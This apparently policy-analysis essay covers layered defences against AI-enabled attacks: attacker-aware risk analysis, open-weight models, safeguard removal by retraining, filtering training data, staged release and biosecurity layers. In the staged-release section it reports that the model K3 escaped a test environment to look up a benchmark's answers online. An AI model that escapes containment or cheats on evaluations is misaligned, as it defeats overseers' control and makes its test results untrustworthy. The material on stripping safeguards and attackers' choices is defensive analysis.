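Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with examples in which the estimate itself changes the risk. Suppose that experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and that the attacker knows the ranking. This attacker avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The third attack is then the most likely, so the attacker's knowledge of the ranking has made it wrong. A less confident attacker might trust the experts and choose whichever attack they ranked first, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

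In their main example, an attacker must choose between two plans, A and B. Both sides believe that A has a 30 per cent chance of working and B a 60 per cent chance. Without extra defences, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from both to 200,000. Standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But an attacker who can find out beforehand that B would fail will switch to A. The table gives the expected deaths under these invented figures, assuming that an attacker who finds that both plans would work picks A.

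| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend only against B | Divide the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is the better choice only if the attacker can learn nothing useful. Dividing the defences leads to more expected deaths in that case, but at most 144,000 whatever the attacker learns. Since defenders often don't know what an attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend the choice whose worst expected result is least bad, an approach called robust optimisation.

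Ezell answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at a real scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts can't allow for knowledge they lack, and that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The logic is sound, but a counterexample can't show how often the formula misleads anyone in practice. The two sides also agree more than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox use probabilities in their example and accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but they mainly object to leaving out the attacker's choices.

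In the same exchange, Ezell cited an American military system for predicting crises, which aimed at 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation in which a naive model, relying mainly on what had happened in earlier periods, came close to that target but missed every new outbreak of conflict. Similarly, someone who predicts each year that no catastrophic AI-enabled attack will happen may have an excellent record without helping anyone prepare.

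Past attacks are a better guide to future ones when attacks are common and methods change slowly. Insurers can therefore set burglary premiums from old claims, even though burglars choose their houses. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil industry has new risk factor* warns that probabilities based on past terrorist attacks are of limited use because terrorists can vary their tactics and targets. Cato Institute's *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* argues that officials should treat terrorism much like other hazards, weighing costs against lives saved. That is a sensible check on spending driven by fear, but it needs data, which don't exist for a major AI-enabled attack. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* offers nine testable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

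### Detection, delay and response

Nuclear security protects a plant and its materials from people who want to sabotage or steal them, whereas nuclear safety protects people from accidents. Security engineers therefore have to assume an intelligent opponent. They organise the defences around three functions: detection, which means noticing an intruder and confirming that the alarm is real; delay, which means slowing the intruder with fences, doors and locks; and response, which means getting guards there in time. An alarm helps only if the remaining barriers delay the intruder for longer than the guards take to arrive.

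Suppose an intruder needs 15 minutes to steal material from a guarded building (these figures are invented). The intruder takes one minute to climb the fence, one to cross the yard, three to break through the outer door, one to reach the strong room, seven to open it, and two to collect the material. After an alarm, the guards need two minutes to check the cameras and six to arrive.

| Alarm | Sounds at | Delay remaining | Guards arrive at | Outcome |
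|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Minute 1 | 14 minutes | Minute 9 | 6 minutes to spare |
| Outer door | Minute 5 | 10 minutes | Minute 13 | 2 minutes to spare |
| Strong room | Minute 13 | 2 minutes | Minute 21 | 6 minutes late |

If each alarm detects an intruder 80 per cent of the time, and the alarms fail independently, only 0.8 per cent of intruders get past all three undetected. But the strong-room alarm sounds too late for the guards to stop the theft. Only the other two alarms can help, so the theft succeeds 4 per cent of the time, five times as often as if all three sounded early enough. A thicker strong-room door wouldn't make that alarm useful, because it sounds only once the door is open. A sensor that detected somebody starting work on the door, at minute 6, would bring the guards at minute 14, just in time.

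Now suppose that the guards take 11 minutes instead of eight. With the original alarms, guards responding to the outer door alarm would arrive a minute late, so only the fence alarm would be useful, and the theft would succeed 20 per cent of the time. A faster intruder causes the same problem. If tools halved the time for every step, the intruder would finish in seven and a half minutes, and guards who needed eight would be late even if the fence alarm worked. AI that speeds up an attack can therefore weaken a defence without defeating any particular part of it.

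*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, a Canadian Nuclear Society paper by Gregoire, explains why such layers aren't independent. Fences, doors and alarms help detect or delay an attacker, but detection and delay are useless without a response. A second alarm backs up the first, but it isn't a separate level of defence as safety engineers use the term. Gregoire notes that safety engineers have plenty of guidance on levels of defence, while nuclear security has none on how to make its levels independent. The paper proposes setting security objectives for each of the five levels of nuclear safety, in a structure that could also apply to cybersecurity.

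Many defences against AI misuse are chains in which each step depends on the others. A DNA supplier that spots a suspicious order needs an investigator to report it to, and the investigator has to act before the customer finds another source. Because neither can stop a determined customer alone, it would be wrong to count them as two layers and multiply their failure rates.

Biosecurity planners have adopted similar chains. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), applies one to pandemics, and Scharfman and Strahle name their layers delay, detect, withstand and combat. The withstand layer has no equivalent in the strong room, where the defenders have lost once the intruder gets away. It can also work without an alarm. GCSP recommends developing germicidal lights, which it expects to reduce airborne and surface pathogens by more than 90 per cent within seconds.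 If such lights prove safe and run all the time, they would protect people in a room before anybody knew there was an outbreak.

### Deterrence and displacement

Deterrence means persuading someone not to attempt an attack. People may hold back because they expect to be punished afterwards (deterrence by punishment) or because they expect the attack to fail (deterrence by denial). Brown and Cox point out that deterrence has no place in the analysis of safety systems, because equipment such as a pump does not choose whether to fail. Against people, a defence may therefore prevent more attacks than its failure rate suggests, because it also deters some attackers from trying.

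Punishment has a weak record in cyberspace, where culprits are often hard to identify. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in work completed in January 2022 that responses to cyber incidents had little effect on adversaries' behaviour, except in the unusual case of the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, acknowledges the prevailing scepticism but argues that deterrence can work if governments also use means outside cyberspace.

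The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026) argues that punishment and denial are increasingly insufficient against biological threats as capabilities spread beyond states. It proposes instead making adversaries less confident that an attack would succeed, spread or bring any advantage, by detecting outbreaks early, tracing their origin and treating people quickly. This might well deter a government with a strategic aim, but it is less likely to deter someone who mainly wants to kill and would regard even a contained outbreak as a success.

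Brown and Cox suggest that defenders can also deter attackers by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. This works only if the countermeasures are good, and Brown and Cox overstate how much defenders gain when an attacker is well informed. In the example with plans A and B, they describe the risk as lowest when the attacker can test both, because the attacker then gives up 28 per cent of the time. But every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack before any extra defences is 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when the attacker has to guess.

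An attacker who meets a strong defence may move to another target, time or method, which criminologists call displacement. Brown and Cox show that past data can badly mislead a defender about displacement. In their hypothetical records, some attackers are elite and others ordinary, but the defender sees only the totals.

| Attackers | Attack A: successes | Attack B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
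| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups do better with attack B, and A's overall success rate is about four times as high only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. The defender, looking at the totals, strengthens the defences against A. If this pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double. Records of AI misuse could mislead in the same way. An attack may have a low success rate because mostly novices have tried it, and the rate could rise sharply once more capable people, or novices with a more capable model, start using it.

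Displacement is rarely complete, though. The attacker may lack the skill or money for the alternative, and some alternatives do less harm. Someone who gives up on causing a pandemic and breaks into one company's network instead still commits a crime, but endangers far fewer people.

### RAND's attacker profiles

In August 2026 RAND published a report by Steph Guerra and colleagues on AI-enabled biological weapons. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the team sorted would-be attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, meaning one whose AI and life-science research is close to America's.

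RAND found that the attackers who are easier to disrupt tend to be harder to deter. Ideologically driven groups outside government, for example, may depend on information and materials that other people control, but threats may have little effect on them. State programmes mostly can't be disrupted by cutting off access, presumably because they have their own laboratories and specialists, but they are easier to deter because their leaders have a country to lose. RAND's nine proposed measures therefore include some for disruption and some for deterrence. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that RAND treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence as well as a response to outbreaks.

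The profiles make a single failure probability for a layer seem even less meaningful. In a hypothetical case, a control on materials might stop 90 per cent of untrained individuals but only 5 per cent of states. The average would depend almost entirely on how many of each the analyst expected. AI could also change which profile a person fits. RAND's team thinks it might lower the technical, operational and motivational barriers to biological weapons. A small group could then gain some of a state's technical ability. That would make it harder to disrupt but no easier to deter, because it would not have gained anything that others could threaten to take away.

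The report covers only events roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, and concentrates on preventing a release. Its trade-off may not hold for a criminal gang that wants a ransom, which can be both easy to disrupt and afraid of prison. RAND also found that several of its measures would weaken if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build. Guerra told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argues for building layered defences before anyone demonstrates that such weapons work.

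### Which design rules still hold

Fixed failure probabilities are much less reliable when an attacker can study a layer and choose when to test it. Planners can get some of the information they need by measuring how long a layer resists attack. Testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with specified tools, and AISI has similarly recorded how much expert time it took to get past the safeguards on AI models. Such figures go out of date as tools improve, but planners can compare them with the time needed to respond. Ordinary failure rates remain useful for equipment beyond the attacker's reach, such as a hospital's emergency generator or an offline backup.

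Diversity still helps if an attacker has to pass several defences in turn, because a trick that defeats one may not work on the next, but it can do harm if the attacker needs to pass only one of several alternatives. An attacker who can order from ten suppliers with different screening methods has ten chances to find a weak one, unless the suppliers all meet the same minimum standard or warn one another about suspicious orders. Nuclear designers rarely face this problem, because no one is directing equipment faults at the weakest component.

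Delay remains valuable because each extra step uses up an attacker's time and money and gives them another chance to make a mistake. It also gives defenders time to patch software or prepare treatments, if they use it. Early detection may matter more for attacks than for accidents, because it leaves more time to respond and stops an attacker from practising without consequences.

Brown and Cox recommend that planners spend less effort predicting where the next attack will come and more on working out which investments would keep essential services running. For a power grid, they care less about whether someone will attack a particular substation than about whether losing it could cause a blackout like the accidental one in the north-eastern United States in 2003. Engineers can study that without knowing anything about the attacker. They can also test their answer by switching equipment off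 in an exercise, whereas nobody can test an estimate of a terrorist's intentions this way.

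## Open models as a route around developers' safeguards

The IAEA's INSAG-10 forbids nuclear plant operators to keep running without one element of defence in depth merely because they have several others. All the elements should normally be available while the reactor is producing power, and an appropriate number at other times. Without this rule, an owner could use each extra layer as an excuse to put off repairing a broken one.

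The rule works because operators can shut down the reactor. If an emergency pump fails, they can repair it before starting again. The developer of a closed model can do much the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI cannot recall copies of that model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

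Hospitals and computer networks can't stop work either while somebody restores the missing layer. The closest equivalent to INSAG's rule would apply before release. Publishing the weights may remove the safeguards for good, so a developer would first have to show that the other layers are enough on their own. For models already in circulation, the only option is to strengthen those other layers, preferably before anyone needs them. The original rule still suits activities that can be paused. For instance, a DNA supplier whose screening system breaks down can hold its orders until the system works again.

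### Are safeguards on closed models pointless?

Three claims are each partly true: open-weight models can do what closed ones can, anyone can remove their safeguards, and attackers will switch to them. If all three were fully true, a developer who made a closed model refuse more requests would only inconvenience honest users.

Open models are close behind closed ones. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues put the capability lag at 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. Özcan and colleagues had cited a range of 5 to 22 months from 2024. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate. For each major open release, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public.

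| Open-weight model | Year | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 175 days |

On this measure the lag hasn't steadily shrunk. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the shortest lag in the table, and Ergo, which came out about four weeks later, has the longest. The lag also grows between releases. On 3 December 2026 K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind, 29 days more than when Moonshot published the weights. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would mean the capabilities had existed for longer than these figures indicate.

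Benchmarks can flatter open models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that K3 was at least four months behind overall and probably six, and thought it did better on tests than in practical use. Mowshowitz added that "the months are denser now", meaning that AI improves more in a month than it used to. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures that help to show why this matters. It estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, where the length of a task is the time it takes a person. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks

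2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.7

times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months (an invented figure), the same lag would mean tasks about three times as long.

The gap has been wider in cybersecurity than in general ability. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 in a simulated attack on a company's network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole exercise in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody had given it access. The exercise had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-guarded network.

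Closed-model safeguards may have contributed to K3's weakness on offensive tasks. An American official has accused Moonshot of "distilling" one of Anthropic's models, which means training K3 on that model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive requests, so Moonshot would have had few answers of that kind to copy. If that is the explanation, filters on a closed model also limited an open one. Any benefit was brief, though, because K3.1 Pro did far better than K3 on offensive tasks only three months later.

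For planners, the current capabilities of open models matter more than how far they trail the leading models. An open model six months behind may still be capable enough to help with a serious attack, and if it is, it will remain so as the leading models improve.

There is less doubt that people can remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards in any model. Developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. But once one person has done it and shared the modified model, others need no special skill to use it. Thousands of open text models adapted to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. Sometimes there is little to remove. When UK AISI / CAISI tested K3, its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting offensive tasks.

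Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that closed models have a similar weakness. Many developers sell a service that lets customers train a closed model further, and researchers have used such services to weaken refusals. But a developer can monitor, tighten or close the service.

Whether attackers switch to open models is the hardest point to establish. The people behind the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse used a closed model although open ones were freely available. Some may have wanted the better model, and others may have lacked the hardware to run a good open one. According to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on one server scores about ten points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. An attacker can rent access to a larger open model, but the company hosting it may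 keep records.

Ordinary users, however, switch models readily. In August 2026, for the first time, an open model received more requests than any other model on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. Someone whose account Anthropic has just closed has more reason to switch than these users do.

The argument therefore shows that closed-model safeguards have a limited effect, but not that they are pointless. The lag between closed and open models protects people only if closed models refuse dangerous requests. If the best closed models answered every request, attackers could use a dangerous capability on the day of launch instead of waiting for an open version.

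### How much a better filter can achieve

A simple calculation shows where the limit lies. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a share *q* of people attempting misuse go to models without safeguards, and that the rest use guarded models, which let through a share *p* of their attempts. The share of all attempts that gets past this stage is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*

If *q* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.1, the result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. If developers then make their safeguards a hundred times better, so that *p* falls to 0.001, the result falls only to about 0.30, because the safeguards don't affect the 30 per cent of attempts that avoid them. Even perfect safeguards couldn't bring the result below *q*.

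A later layer that stops half of all attempts, whichever model the attacker used, would cut the original figure from 0.37 to about 0.19, a much larger gain. Such a layer meets the chemical engineers' first condition for credit because it works even if the model's safeguards fail.

The formula assumes an open model is equally useful to an attacker, which is often untrue. If attempts with open models are a fraction *r* as likely to succeed, the first term becomes *rq*. The formula also holds *q* constant, although stricter safeguards might drive more people to open models. The table shows how much each assumption affects the result.

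| Assumption | Total when *p* = 0.1 | Total when *p* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models are equally useful | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Open models are half as useful | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Open models are a tenth as useful | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Open models are equally useful, and stricter safeguards raise *q* from 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Better safeguards on closed models remove most of the risk when open models are much weaker, so these safeguards are most valuable for capabilities that open models don't yet have. Stricter safeguards can slightly increase the risk when open models are just as good. In this example, the whole gain disappears if about one in ten users of closed models switches to an open one.

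Switching also deprives defenders of information, because a developer can't warn the police or a supplier about an attempt on a private computer. Suppose the later layer stops half of the attempts made with closed models, thanks to developers' warnings, but only a quarter of those made with open ones. The original total of 0.37 would then fall to 0.26, rather than the 0.19 it would reach if the layer stopped half of all attempts. This is a reason to design later layers that don't rely on a warning from the developer.

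The calculation also leaves out how much work each measure takes. Tightening a filter may take a few engineers a month, whereas a national programme that stops half of all attempts could take years. A developer would be foolish to skip an easy improvement because it lowers the total by only a fifth.

### What developers can do before release

Developers can still take steps to reduce misuse of open models before they publish the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews about a dozen measures and identifies two as especially important: choosing the training data and having people with full access to the model audit it.

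Leaving hazardous data out of training works because a model cannot easily use knowledge it never acquired. A study by the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found this method more than ten times as effective at withstanding hostile retraining as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering process that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training but also removed many harmless documents.

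Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering training data was ineffective for gpt-oss. They suggest that filtering gives more durable protection when developers exclude an entire field of science or engineering than when they exclude a narrow topic or try to change an attitude, such as willingness to refuse. No one knows how reliably a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

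Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro in October 2026 provides a rare comparison of a model with and without filtered training data. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as the company trained it further. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises later in training. It removed both from the version it planned to publish, but kept the general programming tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws.

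| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without it K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 percentage points on its predecessor, and the removal cut that gain by only about a sixth. This fits the earlier expectation that filtering would do less for cybersecurity than for biology. The scores don't measure how easily somebody could restore the missing ability with further training. Anyone who found K3.1 Pro too weak could also turn to DeepSeek's model, so one company's restraint has little effect unless its rivals do the same.

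Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. OpenAI used a similar standard for gpt-oss. Before releasing it in August 2025, the company trained a copy to do harm, tested that copy, and concluded that the model did not pose "substantially" greater danger than others already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this a moving target. If every developer compares its model only with those already released, small increases in danger can add up indefinitely without any single release breaking the rule. A fixed limit, based on what the other layers of defence can cope with, would avoid this.

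OpenAI's test was still the right kind. An ordinary test shows how a model behaves as the developer built it, but people who download the weights can change it, so auditors should examine the most harmful version they can produce. Özcan and colleagues complain that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without publishing comparable tests. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models, including restricting the weights of some future models to verified users and approved purposes.

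American policy has so far given these audits little support. In August 2026 the White House presented a plan for voluntary government testing of advanced models, but *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it left out open ones. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the tests were for American closed models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that open-weight models might be reviewed later if they made a breakthrough. Open models need the tests at least as much as closed ones, since nobody can correct them after release, although it makes sense to start with the most capable models.

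Staged release means offering a model first as a service, watching how people use it, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The gap for K3.1 Pro was similar, at 12 days. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) says the company used the time to settle technical details with the firms that would host the model. AISI and its American counterpart published their first results four days before the deadline. However, K3 attracted further scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A stage of two or three months would have given outsiders a better chance of finding such behaviour while Moonshot could still change its plans.

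After releasing an open model, a developer can stop offering downloads, which slows the spread a little, or publish a safer model good enough to replace it. Most ordinary users would probably upgrade, but an attacker who prefers the old version can keep it.

### Using the lag to prepare

The capability lag gives defenders some warning. When a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, they can assume that an open one will have it within months and use that time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues wanted much more adaptation by society alongside efforts to change AI capabilities. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before open models catch up an "adaptation buffer". She considers making good use of it more realistic, and less authoritarian, than having governments keep the technology from spreading. Supporters of nonproliferation argue that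 governments must do so because AI will eventually make massively harmful attacks much easier and enough people would want to carry them out.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the defence. Let *L* be the capability lag, *w* the time before defenders learn of the new ability, and *D* the time they need to build a defence. Society is then exposed for a period of

*w* + *D* − *L*

or not at all if the result is negative. Suppose that the lag is four months and that defenders learn of the ability after half a month. The other times in the table are invented too.

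| Defence | Time needed | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for one program | 1 month | 2.5 months before the open model |
| Offline backups for a group of hospitals | 9 months | 5.5 months after |
| New factory for protective equipment | 48 months | 44.5 months after |

Doubling the lag to eight months would cut the hospitals' exposure to a month and a half, but it would hardly help with the factory. RAND's slowest measures against biological weapons would take even longer to build. Governments therefore have to start on slow defences before any model has the ability in question, and use the lag for patches, training and other quick measures.

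Developers can lengthen the buffer by protecting their models from theft and from competitors who try to copy them through distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes such measures, which Anthropic introduced in October 2026 after reporting industrial-scale attempts. Developers can also warn defenders before launch or give them the model first. Anthropic did the latter with its most capable cyber model, restricting it to a small group of companies, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Warning defenders six months before launch gives them as much extra time as lengthening the lag by six months, and it doesn't require control over anyone else's model.

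Extra time helps only if defenders have the capacity to use it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical software flaws that became known as "Black October". News reports said that cyber incident responders were strained. Lambert, who has long defended open models, took this as a sign that the system was working. That view has some merit, because people were finding and fixing flaws in large numbers. But responders who are already strained have little capacity for a larger surge of flaws, and the next open model could be released before they catch up.

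### The dispute over release

Hardly anyone in the dispute over open models proposes banning them altogether. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, presents the dispute as a contest between Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants America to produce more open models, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who is more cautious. Yet Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. In July 2026, American officials reportedly considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Zhou found that by October Washington had turned to narrower measures, such as restrictions on government purchases.

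The main disagreement is about models that do have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. The case for withholding such models is that nobody can reverse a mistaken release, whereas a mistaken delay postpones the benefits by some months and the developer can end it at any time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models, and Nvidia has an interest in the opposite one because it sells the chips that open models run on, but neither interest affects whether the argument is sound.

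Withholding weights works only if every capable developer does it. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model, by Raschka's measure, so if only American companies stopped publishing weights, attackers would still have the stronger model. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes, but they still required decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. Model weights are much easier to copy than uranium. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks governments can still act, but only at the right points and before the weights are public.

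Gomes fears that restrictions would push people towards smuggled chips, unmonitored tools and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators, leaving governments less aware of what is happening. Much of the evidence concerns export controls on chips and employees who use AI tools their companies prohibit. Although it shows that people get round inconvenient rules, it doesn't establish that attackers could obtain a model that no developer had released. Gomes's objection is stronger for models already in circulation.

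Supporters of open release argue that defenders need these models too. Moonshot gives the example of old software that rarely gets a security review, which a small team could now check with a capable model it runs itself. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, considers preventing the concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. Mozilla mentions a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones without a signal. If a handful of companies decided who may use AI, they would probably not give either group priority.

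These benefits are real, but most of them don't require dangerous capabilities. A speech model, for example, doesn't need knowledge of virology. Security is harder because defenders do need the dangerous capabilities. Developers could offer them first to defenders they have vetted, although the small teams Moonshot has in mind may be the last to qualify.

Adaptation, which Toner prefers, has the advantage that a good societal defence works against open models, stolen models and models that nobody has built yet. It also doesn't require rival companies or governments to agree about releases. But Bernardi and colleagues treated it as a complement to controls on capabilities. The time needed to build defences supports their view, because somebody has to hold back the most capable models in the meantime.

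How long developers should delay publishing a model's weights depends on which defence is missing. A few months may be enough for a software company to patch the flaws that a new model can find, but would make almost no difference to a biological defence that takes four years to build. A developer whose model could seriously help with a biological weapon would therefore have to remove that ability before publishing the weights, or wait until the defence was ready.

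## Layers against biological misuse

Outside the AI model, societies have five main kinds of defence against biological misuse: controlling sensitive data and tools, screening DNA orders, regulating laboratories, watching for outbreaks, and protecting or treating people when a disease spreads. Most of these defences predate modern AI, but how urgently they need strengthening depends partly on how much AI helps would-be attackers.

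### How much AI adds to the risk

One of the first trials found no benefit to attackers from using AI. RAND gave teams of three up to 80 hours to plan an imaginary biological attack. Some had only the internet, while others could also use an AI model. AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, reports that judges scored the plans made with AI an average of 0.22 points lower on a nine-point feasibility scale. The trial did not test laboratory work. RAND published it in January 2024, so the models it tested are several generations old.

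*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts how quickly assessments changed afterwards. In December 2024, a review by researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions concluded that current language models and biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk". Four months later, OpenAI judged that its models were approaching the point where they could make bioterrorist attacks substantially more likely and more frequent. The judgements could both be right, because the review described existing models and OpenAI was anticipating future ones.

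In August 2026, RAND's Steph Guerra still thought that most of the dangerous thresholds lay ahead. But according to Axios, Anthropic announced the same week that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company doesn't offer this ability to general users of its most capable model. The result shows that AI can do some of an expert's design work, but not whether a novice could turn a design into something real, which is the question that matters most for misuse. About 25 experts met in Paris in 2025 to discuss such questions, and RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that the field still didn't fully understand what leading models can do in biology or how much harm they might enable.

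Some analysts think older weaknesses deserve more attention than AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that pathogens and toxins can already cause harm without AI, and wants policies that work whatever the source of the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system is "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some classes of threat. If that is right, even a perfect filter on every AI model would leave the country exposed to natural outbreaks, accidents and attackers who don't need AI.

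This disagreement matters a great deal for deciding how strict model-level safeguards should be, but less for the societal layers, since a hospital needs protective equipment whether or not AI helped to cause the outbreak. For those layers, it mainly affects how quickly governments need to act. If AI adds little, they can repair old weaknesses at an ordinary pace, but if it soon lets many more people attempt an attack, a ten-year programme will finish too late.

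### Who runs the layers, and under what law

Each layer has different owners, and the rules that bind them vary in strength. The table gives the main ones as of late 2026.

| Layer | Who runs it | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and tools | Research funders, database owners, software developers | No comprehensive federal law | The AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models but exempts models built solely for research | AISI tests leading models by agreement with developers |
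| DNA orders | DNA suppliers, makers of DNA synthesis machines | Screening is a condition of federal research funding | The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 | The government issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 |
| Laboratories and materials | Laboratories, safety regulators, police | Laboratories with listed pathogens or toxins must register and have their staff vetted | Directives protect workers and contain modified microbes; member states set most security rules | The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes laboratories declare listed pathogens and toxins |
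| Disease surveillance | Doctors, laboratories, health agencies | States decide which diseases doctors must report | Member states must alert one another to serious cross-border threats | Doctors and laboratories must report listed diseases |
| Protection and response | Hospitals, employers, manufacturers, health agencies | The medicines regulator can authorise unapproved products in an emergency | Members can buy medicines jointly but run their own health services | The medicines regulator can authorise temporary supply in an emergency |

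Legal duties are firmest in the oldest layers. Doctors have had to report certain diseases for more than a century, but the idea of a government restricting a biological dataset because an AI model could learn from it is only a few years old.

### Sensitive data and tools

Controls on data and tools aim to restrict the most hazardous information to scientists with a legitimate use for it, and to keep it out of the training data of models that anyone can download. Drug companies already restrict much of their data for commercial reasons. Guerra is more concerned about open tools and data from universities and research institutes. She proposes tiered access, in which most biological data would stay open and only vetted scientists could use the datasets most vulnerable to misuse.

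Restricting data could slow work that saves lives, since open data has helped biology advance. The harm depends largely on how narrow the restricted tier is. A rule that covers a few datasets and gives university researchers a decision on access within days does little harm, but one that covers whole fields could do more harm than it prevents. Published data, like published model weights, cannot be recalled, so these controls work best for data that scientists have not yet produced.

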